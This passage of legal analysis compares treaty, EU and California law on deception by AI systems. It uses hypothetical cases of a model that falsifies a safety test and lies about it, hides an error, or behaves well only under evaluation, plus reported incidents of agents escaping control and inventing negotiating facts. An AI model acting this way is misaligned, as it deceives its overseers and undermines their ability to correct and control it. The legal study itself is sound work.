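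By February 2024 the negotiators had provisionally agreed on the deception clause, but the United Nations' *Further revised draft text of the convention* (2024) still allowed a "fraudulent, dishonest or criminal intent". The word "criminal" was later removed because, as the chair explained in the United Nations' *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (2024), some states feared that it would accidentally expand the offence, and the deception clause had already considerably widened the article.

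The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) notes that the drafts can have value for interpreting the final text. A defendant accused of keeping quiet could argue that governments had considered a rule on non-disclosure and left it out. A prosecutor could reply that "deception" has no fixed meaning in the convention and already includes some silences in national law. National laws differ on which silences count, and Article 13 leaves this difference in place.

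### Signatures, ratifications and proposals for new offences

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is not yet in force. According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), 96 countries had signed it by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. It will take effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification, under a provision quoted in the United Nations treaty register. The three countries are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, which all ratified between February and April 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

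The United States has not signed the treaty, although it supported the deception clause in 2023. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) said that reaching forty ratifications would probably take several years, and the pace so far is consistent with that.

Some governments already want to add offences through a protocol, a supplementary treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, and that Russia has proposed an offence covering the criminal use of AI. The Chinese offence appears to be about people who use AI to mislead others. Reading "spread" to cover a model that gives its own developer a false answer would be strained.

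The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants states to ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international rules leave a real gap. A ban on deceiving people who oversee AI might pass that test more easily than most of the proposals, because Article 13 does not protect an overseer who loses no property. Norway objects to new offences where technology doesn't materially change the conduct. That objection is weaker here, because an AI system can mislead overseers even when no human has lied.

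States will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol. But the conference of the parties can consider adopting one only once the convention has at least sixty parties, twenty more than it needs to take effect.

### The Budapest Convention

Much of Article 13 comes from the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, the first international treaty on cybercrime. It had 80 parties by July 2025, according to the European Commission. Article 8 of the Budapest Convention covers tampering with data and interfering with a computer system, but not deceiving a person. Its explanatory report describes the problem as manipulation of data processing, for example by feeding incorrect data into a computer. Lying to a person was presumably left to countries' existing fraud offences.

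Article 8 also requires a loss of property and a dishonest intent to gain. Under the explanatory report, the loss must be direct, though the article itself does not require this. The European Commission considers the report a helpful but informal guide to the provisions that the UN convention took from the Budapest Convention. If courts applied the directness requirement to Article 13 of the UN convention, they would bring it closer to German law, and losses from an accident long after a deceptive safety test would probably be too remote to count.

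According to the report, using a program to compare prices on shopping sites is not fraud, even if a site has not authorised the program's visits and loses business as a result, because such ordinary competition lacks dishonest intent. An AI purchasing agent that invents a rival offer is different because it deceives the seller, although both programs help a buyer pay less.

The two conventions describe the gain differently. Under the Budapest Convention, the offender must aim for an "economic benefit", while under Article 13 the aim must be "a gain in money or other property", a phrase close to the one in England's Fraud Act. A developer that avoids the cost of retraining a model has clearly obtained an economic benefit, but it is less certain that it has gained money, unless a court follows the English rule that keeping what one already has is a gain.

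### Silence in the EU's rules on budget fraud

EU law treats silence as fraud in some cases. Article 3 of Directive 2017/1371 requires member states to punish several kinds of intentional fraud against the EU's budget. For grants and similar spending, fraud includes presenting false, incorrect or incomplete statements that lead to the misappropriation or wrongful retention of EU money. It also includes failing to disclose information "in violation of a specific obligation", if the silence has the same effect.

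The directive treats non-disclosure as fraud only when it violates a specific obligation, which avoids much of the disagreement between national laws. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that good faith required a recipient of funds to speak, because a law or grant agreement must already have required the disclosure. The directive took this wording from a 1995 convention that Britain, France and Germany all joined, so both common-law and civil-law countries have accepted it.

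The directive links the false statement or the silence directly to the effect on the budget and doesn't mention a mistaken official, so prosecutors need not prove what anyone at the paying authority believed. Fraud involving grants doesn't require an aim of gain either, although member states may require one for public procurement. For value added tax, even a correct statement can be fraudulent if it serves to disguise unpaid tax.

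This would solve several problems for an AI regulator, but the directive still applies only when the conduct affects public money. If an EU research grant required a developer to report known errors in its safety scores, the developer could commit this offence by deliberately hiding one to keep the grant. Hiding the same error to obtain a licence would not be this offence if no public money was involved.

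### Why the Vienna Convention leaves fraud undefined

Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, if a state's "fraudulent conduct" leads another negotiating state to conclude a treaty, the deceived state can invoke the fraud to invalidate its consent. It need not show a financial loss. If one government lied about its AI systems' test results to persuade another to accept a treaty with weak safety rules, the second government could try to invoke this article.

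The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, deliberately left fraud undefined. It explained in its 1966 commentary that most legal systems have a concept of fraud but differ on its scope, and that international cases were too rare to offer much guidance. It therefore stated the general idea and left the details to governments and international tribunals. According to the commentary, however, "fraudulent conduct" includes false statements, misrepresentations and other deceitful acts that lead a state to give consent it would otherwise have withheld.

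This has caused little trouble, mainly because states have hardly ever invoked the article. But national courts in dozens of countries would have to apply a ban on AI deception, with no common court to correct them. Some of those courts would decide whether to send people to prison.

Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state loses the right to rely on fraud if, after learning the facts, it agrees that the treaty is valid or behaves as though it accepts its validity. A similar rule for AI would encourage regulators to act promptly when they discover that a model misled them, but it could leave the public unprotected if a regulator delayed.

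### How model contract rules deal with silence

Two sets of model contract rules, neither of them a treaty, offer a compromise between the French and English views of silence. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works to harmonise private law, publishes principles that companies can choose for international commercial contracts. European academics published the Draft Common Frame of Reference in 2009 as a model for private law in Europe.

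Article 3.2.5 of the UNIDROIT Principles lets a party avoid a contract that resulted from the other party's fraud. Fraud includes deliberately withholding something that the other party should have disclosed under "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". This is consistent with the French idea that honesty sometimes requires a person to speak. It also leaves room for the English view that a business can usually keep what it knows to itself, because commercial standards often allow that. The American Uniform Commercial Code uses almost the same phrase in its definition of good faith.

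The Common Frame's rule, II.–7:205, is more detailed. Silence is fraudulent if somebody intends it to cause a mistake and if good faith and fair dealing, or a specific duty to give information before a contract, required disclosure. To decide what fair dealing required, a court considers all the circumstances, including:

- whether the silent party had special expertise;
- what it cost that party to acquire the information;
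- whether the other party could reasonably have obtained it by other means;
- how important the information apparently was to the other party.

The case of the Baldus photographs shows how these factors can conflict. The buyer knew about photography, and the photographer's fame would obviously have mattered to Mrs Boucher. But the buyer had probably spent time learning this, and Mrs Boucher could have asked an expert before naming a price. A rule that always forced buyers to share what they knew would give them less reason to learn it.

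The factors favour disclosure more clearly in the hypothetical silence case, where a model detects an error that inflates its own safety score. The model found the error during its ordinary work, so such discoveries do not need to be encouraged by letting the finder keep them secret. The score matters greatly to the developer's decision. The only real doubt is whether the developer could easily have found the error by reading the model's records.

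Fair dealing is a sensible standard for cancelling a contract, and perhaps for withdrawing a licence. It is too uncertain for a criminal offence, since a defendant might learn only at trial how a judge weighed the Common Frame's four factors. The EU rule covers less non-disclosure because it requires a specific obligation, but it gives much clearer warning. A regulator could use the four factors to decide which disclosure duties to impose, then prosecute only breaches of those written duties.

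### Drafting devices that let different legal systems sign

Treaty drafters rarely make states adopt identical laws, and they commonly let a state add an element to an offence. Article 12 of the UN convention covers computer-related forgery, which means creating inauthentic data with the intent that others treat it as authentic for legal purposes. Its second paragraph allows a state to narrow the offence by also requiring "an intent to defraud, or a similar dishonest or criminal intent".

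Azerbaijan has used this freedom in two other articles. It will punish unauthorised access to a computer only if the offender got past security measures with a dishonest purpose, such as obtaining data. It will punish interference with data only if serious harm results. Such flexibility would greatly weaken an AI treaty, because if states could add a requirement of serious harm, some might exclude every deception that an overseer discovered before an accident.

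Drafters can also list alternative terms. Several articles let states require a particular kind of intent, and governments disagreed about whether to call it "dishonest", "criminal" or "unlawful". The chair settled on "dishonest or criminal" because legal systems use different terms for this kind of intent. The fraud article kept the narrower "fraudulent or dishonest intent" and does not let states add further elements.

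Drafters can also leave a disputed matter to domestic law. When governments could not agree on when childhood ends, the chair removed the general definition of "child" and left it to each state's law, but set a uniform age of 18 for sexual abuse material. The words "without right" give states further flexibility. According to the European Commission, they exclude conduct with a legitimate or authorised purpose, such as scientific work or a police investigation.

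Domestic law also affects who can be liable. The convention requires states to make companies liable for its offences, subject to each state's legal principles. Vietnam has declared that companies will face criminal liability only within the scope of its criminal code, but may otherwise face civil or administrative liability. An AI treaty would probably need to give states the same freedom, because German criminal law does not punish companies.

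A treaty can instead require states to achieve an equivalent result without using identical wording. The February 2024 draft contained such a rule for the convention's defined terms. The chair removed it from the text because most states thought it was already generally accepted. It now appears in the United Nations' *Interpretative notes on specific articles of the draft convention* (2024), which allow a state to use its own terms if its laws cover the same concepts and "offer an equivalent framework". The notes guide states but are not an authoritative interpretation.

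The rule does not help with "deception", because the convention does not define it. The treaty has to describe the result that two laws should both achieve before anyone can judge whether they are equivalent.

The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials shows how a treaty can work without uniform national laws. Its official commentaries call for "functional equivalence" among national measures, and a working group of member countries examines each country's law and enforcement. A similar group for an AI deception treaty could give each government the facts of a test case and ask which of its laws would apply.

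Too much flexibility weakens cooperation between countries. Under the UN convention, a state can refuse extradition or legal assistance if the conduct is not a crime in both countries. A company's managers might therefore avoid extradition if their own country defined deception more narrowly than the country requesting it.

### Article 13(c) and the four test cases

The table applies route (c) to the four cases, first as adopted and then without requiring loss of property or an aim of gain. As before, the assumption is that a court attributes the model's conduct and intent to a person and treats a deceived developer as separate from its system.

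| Case | Article 13(c) as adopted | Without the property elements |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | No loss so far | Covered |
| Silence | No loss so far, and perhaps no deception | Covered only if silence can be deception |
| Changed conduct | No loss so far | Covered if conduct alone can be deception |
| Money | Covered if the seller suffered a loss | Covered |

Courts applying the same article would disagree about the money case. If the goods were worth only the $90,000 that the seller accepted, a German court would probably find no loss of property, while an English court could find one. If the company's managers were in Germany, an English request for their extradition might fail because their conduct would not be a crime under German law.

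In the false-answer case, the missing loss could come from a later accident, such as the released model destroying a customer's valuable data. But the prosecution would still have to prove a dishonest aim of gain, which a model that lied only to avoid retraining would not obviously have.

The forgery article, Article 12, better fits the earlier part of that case, when the model altered a test result before lying about it. The article requires neither a loss nor an aim of gain, but the developer or a regulator would have to rely on the result for a legal purpose, such as a licence application. According to the explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, which has a nearly identical forgery article, states must at least cover deception about who issued the data and may also cover false contents. Rewriting a log so that it still appears to come unchanged from the testing software should meet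 even the narrower standard, though giving a false answer about the log would not.

Without the property elements, route (c) fits the false-answer case well, because the developer approved a release it would otherwise have stopped. The shortened clause could also cover the changed-conduct case, since courts in all the countries compared accept that conduct can mislead in some circumstances. The treaty should still include the words "by conduct" to avoid a dispute, and it would need an express duty to disclose to cover silence reliably.

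However, the shortened clause would be far too broad as a general criminal offence. It would cover someone who texts a friend a false excuse so that the friend goes to a party without them. The property elements keep such lies out of the criminal courts, so a treaty that dropped them would need another limit, such as restricting the offence to decisions by AI overseers.

The words "without right" should stay, because developers sometimes instruct a model to deceive evaluators as an authorised test of whether the evaluators would notice. The requirement that somebody acted on the deception is harder to justify. If a developer sees through a model's false answer and stops the release, even the shortened clause does not apply, and a prosecutor would have to rely on whatever national law provides for attempts.

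## How EU and California AI laws define deception

The European Union and California already have laws on deception by AI systems, and neither law requires the deceived person to lose money. The EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of systems whose deceptive techniques are likely to cause significant harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state if a model deceives them in a way that points to a possible catastrophe, but it does not ban the deception itself. Both laws can apply even if no human intended to deceive anyone, unlike the fraud offences of France, Germany and the common-law countries.

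### The four conditions of the EU ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, and the ban applies only if a case meets all of them:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
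3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this as a fifth condition.

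The third condition resembles the UN cybercrime convention's requirement that a person do something they "would not otherwise" do. The fourth is wider than Indian cheating law because the harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived. If a model deceived a regulator into approving it, harm to the public would count.

The Act does not define "deceptive techniques". According to the Commission, they involve presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. "Presenting" suggests a statement, so the definition may not cover silence. However, the Commission draws on EU consumer law to interpret the third condition, and that law also prohibits misleading omissions.

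A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because these are the highest fines in the Act, the Commission says in its guidelines that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Deception that nobody intended

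The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change people's behaviour. The final text added the words "or the effect", as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, so an authority does not have to prove that anyone intended to mislead the victim.

In the European Commission's view, the "objective" can belong to the provider (the company that develops and markets the system), the deployer (the organisation that uses it) or even the system itself. A system may learn to deceive during reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, simply because deception improves its performance.

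The effect is enough even without such an objective. In the Commission's example, a provider wants its chatbot to promote a healthy lifestyle, but the chatbot encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give one of them a heart attack. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect users to follow the advice and did not take appropriate precautions.

The ban could still require intent, because "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" might mean that deception must be purposeful too. The Commission applies "purposefully" only to manipulation and treats deceptive techniques as a separate category. A company could argue that a narrow interpretation requires applying the word to deception as well.

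The Commission also thinks the effect need not have happened yet, as long as there is enough evidence that it is likely. It takes this approach from consumer law, where an authority does not have to show that an advertisement changed anyone's purchase. But Article 5(1)(a) refers to "causing them to take a decision", which seems to require an actual decision, so a court might interpret it more narrowly than the Commission does in its guidelines.

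Authorities normally judge the likely effect on an average member of the group that the system affects. For a model under test, that would presumably be an average evaluator, so a lie that most evaluators would see through might not count even if it fooled one of them. The Commission allows authorities to consider the actual victim where an average person is a poor guide, for instance when a system tailors its messages to one individual. French contract law goes further and protects victims of dol even if they were careless.

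### Likely harm and what the provider could foresee

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Deaths, injuries and the destruction of property qualify, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not.

The harm need only be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before an accident. Unlike a German criminal court, it does not have to calculate a loss. But the requirement could exclude the rare catastrophes that worry AI researchers most, because an authority would struggle to call an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance "reasonably likely", however severe.

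Under the guidelines, authorities should also consider whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures to prevent it. In practice, this standard is close to negligence, because a company can breach the ban without intent but is not responsible for everything its systems do.

This also explains why the Commission leaves out most hallucinations, its term for false information that a generative AI system produces without its developers intending it. Such errors may not count as deceptive techniques, given the current limits of the technology, particularly if:

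- the provider has told users about the system's limitations;
- it has built in suitable safeguards; and
- nobody intends or deploys the system for sensitive uses, such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely.

These criteria mostly concern the provider's precautions and the setting, so they offer little help in deciding whether a particular false answer was a deception or a mistake. A model that falsely denies altering a test result might have produced a plausible answer without using any record of its actions. Evidence that it had retrieved the record before answering would make hallucination a less likely explanation.

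### Systems that behave well under evaluation

One of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is a system that learns to identify when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The guidelines call this "particularly dangerous" because it defies external human oversight. The supporting footnote cites a collection of anecdotes from research on digital evolution.

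The example is nearly identical to the hypothetical changed-conduct case. It supports the view that conduct alone can deceive, a point that remains uncertain in German criminal law. It also suggests that evaluators can be victims, although the ban's stated purpose is to protect people's autonomy.

But the Commission says only that such a system "may be prohibited" if significant harm is reasonably likely. A model that was polite during tests and rude afterwards would therefore not break the ban.

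### Developers deceived before release

The ban generally does not protect developers before a model reaches the market, which is when they make their most important safety decisions. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a system goes on the market or into service. The Commission explains that developers should be free to experiment, even with techniques that might count as manipulative in a consumer product.

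That makes sense if the danger is to consumers, who cannot yet use the system, but less sense if the potential victim is the engineer who must decide whether the system is safe enough to release.

The exclusion does not cover testing under real-world conditions, such as trying out facial recognition in the street, or putting a system into service for the company's own use. A developer that uses an unreleased model to handle customer complaints has probably put it into service. If the developer uses the model only for AI research, a separate exclusion for systems developed solely for scientific research might apply.

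The Act applies to the model once the developer releases it, even though it came out of exempt research. But the authority must show that the released system deploys deceptive techniques. A model that still changes its behaviour when tested could meet that condition, because national authorities may want to test it again. The condition is much harder to meet if a model gave one false answer in the laboratory and has not deceived anyone since.

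### California's reportable incidents

SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, covers the period before release much better (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A model trained more efficiently could be just as dangerous and remain outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update this definition.

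Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Deception is the fourth. It is reportable if:

- the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer";
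- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour; and
- the manner of the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under California's SB 53, deception can count as an incident even if it harms nobody. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that legislators responded to opponents by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, but they did not add this limit to deception.

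California's law does not define "deceptive techniques". Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, tells developers where to report incidents but does not explain the term. The word "techniques" suggests a method, so it is unclear whether a single lie would count. The words "to subvert" could refer either to what the model was trying to do or to the result. On the first reading, a developer would need evidence of the model's purpose before it knew whether it had to report the incident.

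California's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than the EU's exclusion for research and testing. A developer need not report deception if evaluators instructed the model to hide its abilities to see whether they could catch it, but the exclusion does not apply if the model hides the same abilities during an ordinary safety test.

The catastrophic-risk requirement limits SB 53 to extreme dangers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident where it does one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The red line that the scientists drew in Beijing also covers only misunderstandings about specific dangers, but it protects regulators too, whom SB 53's deception rule leaves out.

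"Materially increased" is also hard to apply, because discovering a deception changes the developer's evidence about the danger without making the model more dangerous. The word "demonstrates" suggests that a change in evidence is enough, but the law gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

The definition leaves out a lot, as an attack in July 2026 showed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control that injures nobody is not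 reportable in itself. It could become reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitors to escape and the deception demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk.

### The deadlines for reporting

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

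Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. This is unavoidable, because a developer cannot report a deception it does not know about, but it means that the most successful deceptions, which are never discovered, never trigger a deadline. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

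Other duties reduce this problem only partly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that dealing with catastrophic risk requires verified compliance, whereas the law requires companies to disclose their intentions.

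New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require incident reports. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that none of the three states specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. This matters especially for deception, because an investigator needs the model's written reasoning, actions and answers to establish that a false answer was not merely a mistake. A report without those records may be impossible to check.

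The law's supporters wanted more evidence about AI risks before imposing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends that approach but says California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI called for stronger safeguards in August 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

In November the state government recommended wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. It also wants independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such testing could uncover deceptions that a developer had missed, both before and after release.

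### Crimes "if committed by a human"

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by reference to criminal law. One way a model can create such a risk is by acting, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense", if a human had done it.

A court applies the test by asking whether a human who did what the model did would have committed the crime. In California, a person commits theft by false pretense by knowingly using a false statement to persuade an owner to hand over property, if the owner relies on the statement. If an AI agent invented a charity and collected donations for itself, the court would ask whether a person who did the same would be guilty, and would not have to decide whether an AI system can be a criminal.

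Judging a model's conduct as if a human had done it avoids the need for a new definition of fraud, but the court must still deal with intent. A human who repeats a false statement believing it is true commits no crime, so the court must decide what the imagined human knows. It could give that person the knowledge shown in the model's records, but it would then have to decide what counts as a model's knowledge. Or it could assume a guilty mind whenever the outward conduct looks like theft, which would treat innocent errors as theft.

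The test also has the same limits as the crime it borrows. Theft law protects property, and a person who lies to an engineer to get a model approved has not obviously stolen anything. SB 53 therefore needs its separate rule on deceiving developers.

If a treaty used the test of whether a human would have committed a crime, the results would differ between countries. A bare lie told to obtain money can be fraud in England but is generally not escroquerie in France. The treaty would first have to choose one country's crime or define its own.

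### The four cases under both laws

The table assumes that the model is large enough for SB 53 and that the companies do business in the EU.

| Case | EU ban | Report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | Not during testing before release | Yes, if it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk |
| Silence | Not during testing before release | Doubtful |
| Changed conduct | Possible once the model is on the market | Only if the model also deceived its developer |
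| Money | Only if the harm is significant | No |

The strongest case for applying SB 53 is the model's false answer about the altered safety test, because the lie undermines the developer's controls. The developer would probably have to report the deception within 15 days of discovering it if the test measured whether the model could help build a biological weapon, but not if it measured errors in restaurant recommendations.

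In the silence case, even if an omission can deceive, failing to mention an error is hardly a "technique" without more evidence. The argument for reporting would be much stronger if the model's written reasoning included a decision to stay silent so that the developer would not tighten its controls.

In the changed-conduct case, the advantage shifts from SB 53 to the EU ban. The EU guidelines describe this behaviour almost exactly, while SB 53 concerns deception of the developer rather than a regulator. The EU ban still has a timing problem if the regulator tested the model before it went on the market. The provider would also have a strong defence if it had tested carefully and could not have foreseen the harm.

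The money case meets most of the EU conditions. The company is using an AI system, and the invented rival offer changed the seller's decision. The ban does not require human intent. The remaining condition is significant harm, which a $10,000 loss might be for a small business but probably not for a large one. If the agent did the same to thousands of sellers, the scale would count in favour of applying the ban.

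SB 53 does not require anyone to report the invented offer, because the agent did not deceive its developer and the sum is far below $1 billion. Reaching that amount would take 100,000 such sales, all as part of a single incident.

### Why the duties fall on companies

Neither law imposes a duty on the AI system. The EU ban applies to those who market or use the system, and the system's deceptive behaviour is a property of the product, like faulty brakes on a car. In California, a developer violates SB 53 by failing to report a model's deception, but the deception itself is not a violation.

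Under the EU and California laws, it matters less whether a company legally shares its model's knowledge, because an EU authority can ask what the provider could have foreseen, and California can ask when the developer discovered the deception. SB 53 can also require a developer to report deception of which it is itself the victim, which avoids the problem that a company ordinarily cannot defraud itself.

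SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A developer that unknowingly passes on its model's false test result has a defence if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence is narrower than in English deceit law, which excuses an honest belief even if it is unreasonable. A developer that ignored clear signs that its model had altered the test could therefore be liable under SB 53 even if it believed the result. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

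California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack also targets the company, OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit on 15 November. The complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It describes OpenAI's models as often taking deceptive actions, but the deception it seeks to hold someone responsible for is the company's, which it alleges misled the public about its safeguards.

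## Whose intent counts when an AI system deceives

French dol, German fraud and common-law deceit all require a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false. The law does not recognise an AI system as a person capable of such a state of mind, and often no human intended the falsehood or even knew about it. Young (2026) points out in *When chatbots mislead* that the rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency.

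Lawyers and AI researchers have suggested three ways around the problem of intent when an AI system deceives. Courts could treat the system's conduct as the company's, or hold the company to a standard of reasonable care regardless of anyone's intent. Alternatively, the law could define the system's own intent by its behavior.

### A company that did not know

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that it can persuade more people to sign agreements by making false statements about the company's products, and it does so. No employee reads the messages before they go out.

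Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to induce people into certain agreements by knowingly or recklessly making false statements. The system cannot commit this crime, and the company generally can only if a court can attribute a relevant human's state of mind to the company. Since no human knew about the lies, the prosecution would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. That may be difficult because the company, though it knew the system was writing to investors, did not know what any particular message said and may have thought lies highly unlikely.

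The Law Commission calls such cases "liability gaps" and does not assume that every gap needs filling, because the law already leaves some harm without anyone to blame. That is reasonable for a freak accident but less persuasive for a system that lies because lying works, since the company profits from the lies and has little reason to look for them.

### Treating the system's conduct as the company's

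Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, make the most thorough case for attribution. They argue that legal intent has never simply described a mental state. Courts infer it from conduct, and they convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew. In contract law, the outward appearance of intent is enough. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking.

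On this view, a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a company without deciding whether the system is a person. A company that tells a human agent to get the best available terms bears the risk of how they do it, including any lies they tell within their authority. Gervais and Nay see no reason to treat software differently, particularly because the company often understands its system better than the other side.

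The paper supports this claim with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system despite missing software, locked files, a network port already in use and a configuration that became corrupted halfway through. The order and severity of these failures varied at random over 50 trials. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It changed its approach, sometimes switching to another programming language, and it finished more often when all four failures occurred together than when they were mild. It sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the task with a different one. Courts often treat this kind of persistence in humans as evidence of purpose.

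Zero changes of goal in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A bigger limitation is that persistence at a task is no evidence either way about whether the agent would mean to mislead anyone.

The other experiment is closer to the hypothetical money case. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. One was told to minimise cost, keep its options open and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a script. Every session ended in agreement, usually in under half the permitted rounds, but the agents also invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that such deception predictably results from letting an agent pursue a good deal, so a company that deploys one can hardly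 claim that it did not expect the deception.

They describe the misrepresentation as consistent but do not report how often it occurred. Claude Code, an AI system, built, ran and provisionally evaluated both experiments with minimal human steering, so independent replication would be valuable. An invented budget ceiling is also close to the kind of bargaining bluff that a US appeals court has held is not wire fraud.

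This argument fits English law less well. Gervais and Nay rely on the American version of vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and concludes that existing law can generally deal with it. But Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool under English law, because the tool is not a person.

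A company might still be responsible for a chatbot's statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf, as a business that puts a chatbot on its website probably does. This is a prediction. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that no English authority settles whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. Someone who merely passes on a text as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

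A company has not necessarily committed deceit even if the AI system's words count as its own. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's test, under which the developer or user must have intended the false output or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended somebody to believe it. The taskforce is willing to attribute the system's statement to a company, but it looks for the guilty state of mind in a human.

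The farm case does not close this gap, because the court held the seller to what his words reasonably conveyed without needing to find that he had lied. Being bound by a bargain an AI agent made is also much milder than being liable for fraud.

Gervais and Nay are cautious about criminal law. They reject attributing intent to the machine, because punishment requires someone who can deserve blame. They would ask whether the people who deployed the system were reckless, which the US Model Penal Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Law Commission expects awareness of the risk to be hard to prove, but Gervais and Nay think this will become easier as evidence of deceptive agents accumulates. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court could also treat a company that deliberately avoided testing its system as if it had known what the tests would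 have shown.

This is convincing if a company's own tests showed its agent lying. A published experiment with other agents is much weaker evidence of what a particular manager knew.

### When the company is the victim

Attribution is meant to identify a culprit, but it works worst in the false-answer case, where a model has altered a safety test and denies it to its own developer. If the law treats the model's knowledge as the developer's, then the developer is taken to have known that the result was false and cannot count as a victim of the deception.

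The law could attribute knowledge for some purposes and not others. It makes sense to treat a bookkeeper's knowledge as his employer's when he falsifies accounts to cheat customers, but not when he does it to steal from the employer. In the second case the employer can sue the bookkeeper, but a developer deceived by its own AI system has no one else to sue. A ban on AI systems deceiving their developers therefore cannot rely on attribution alone.

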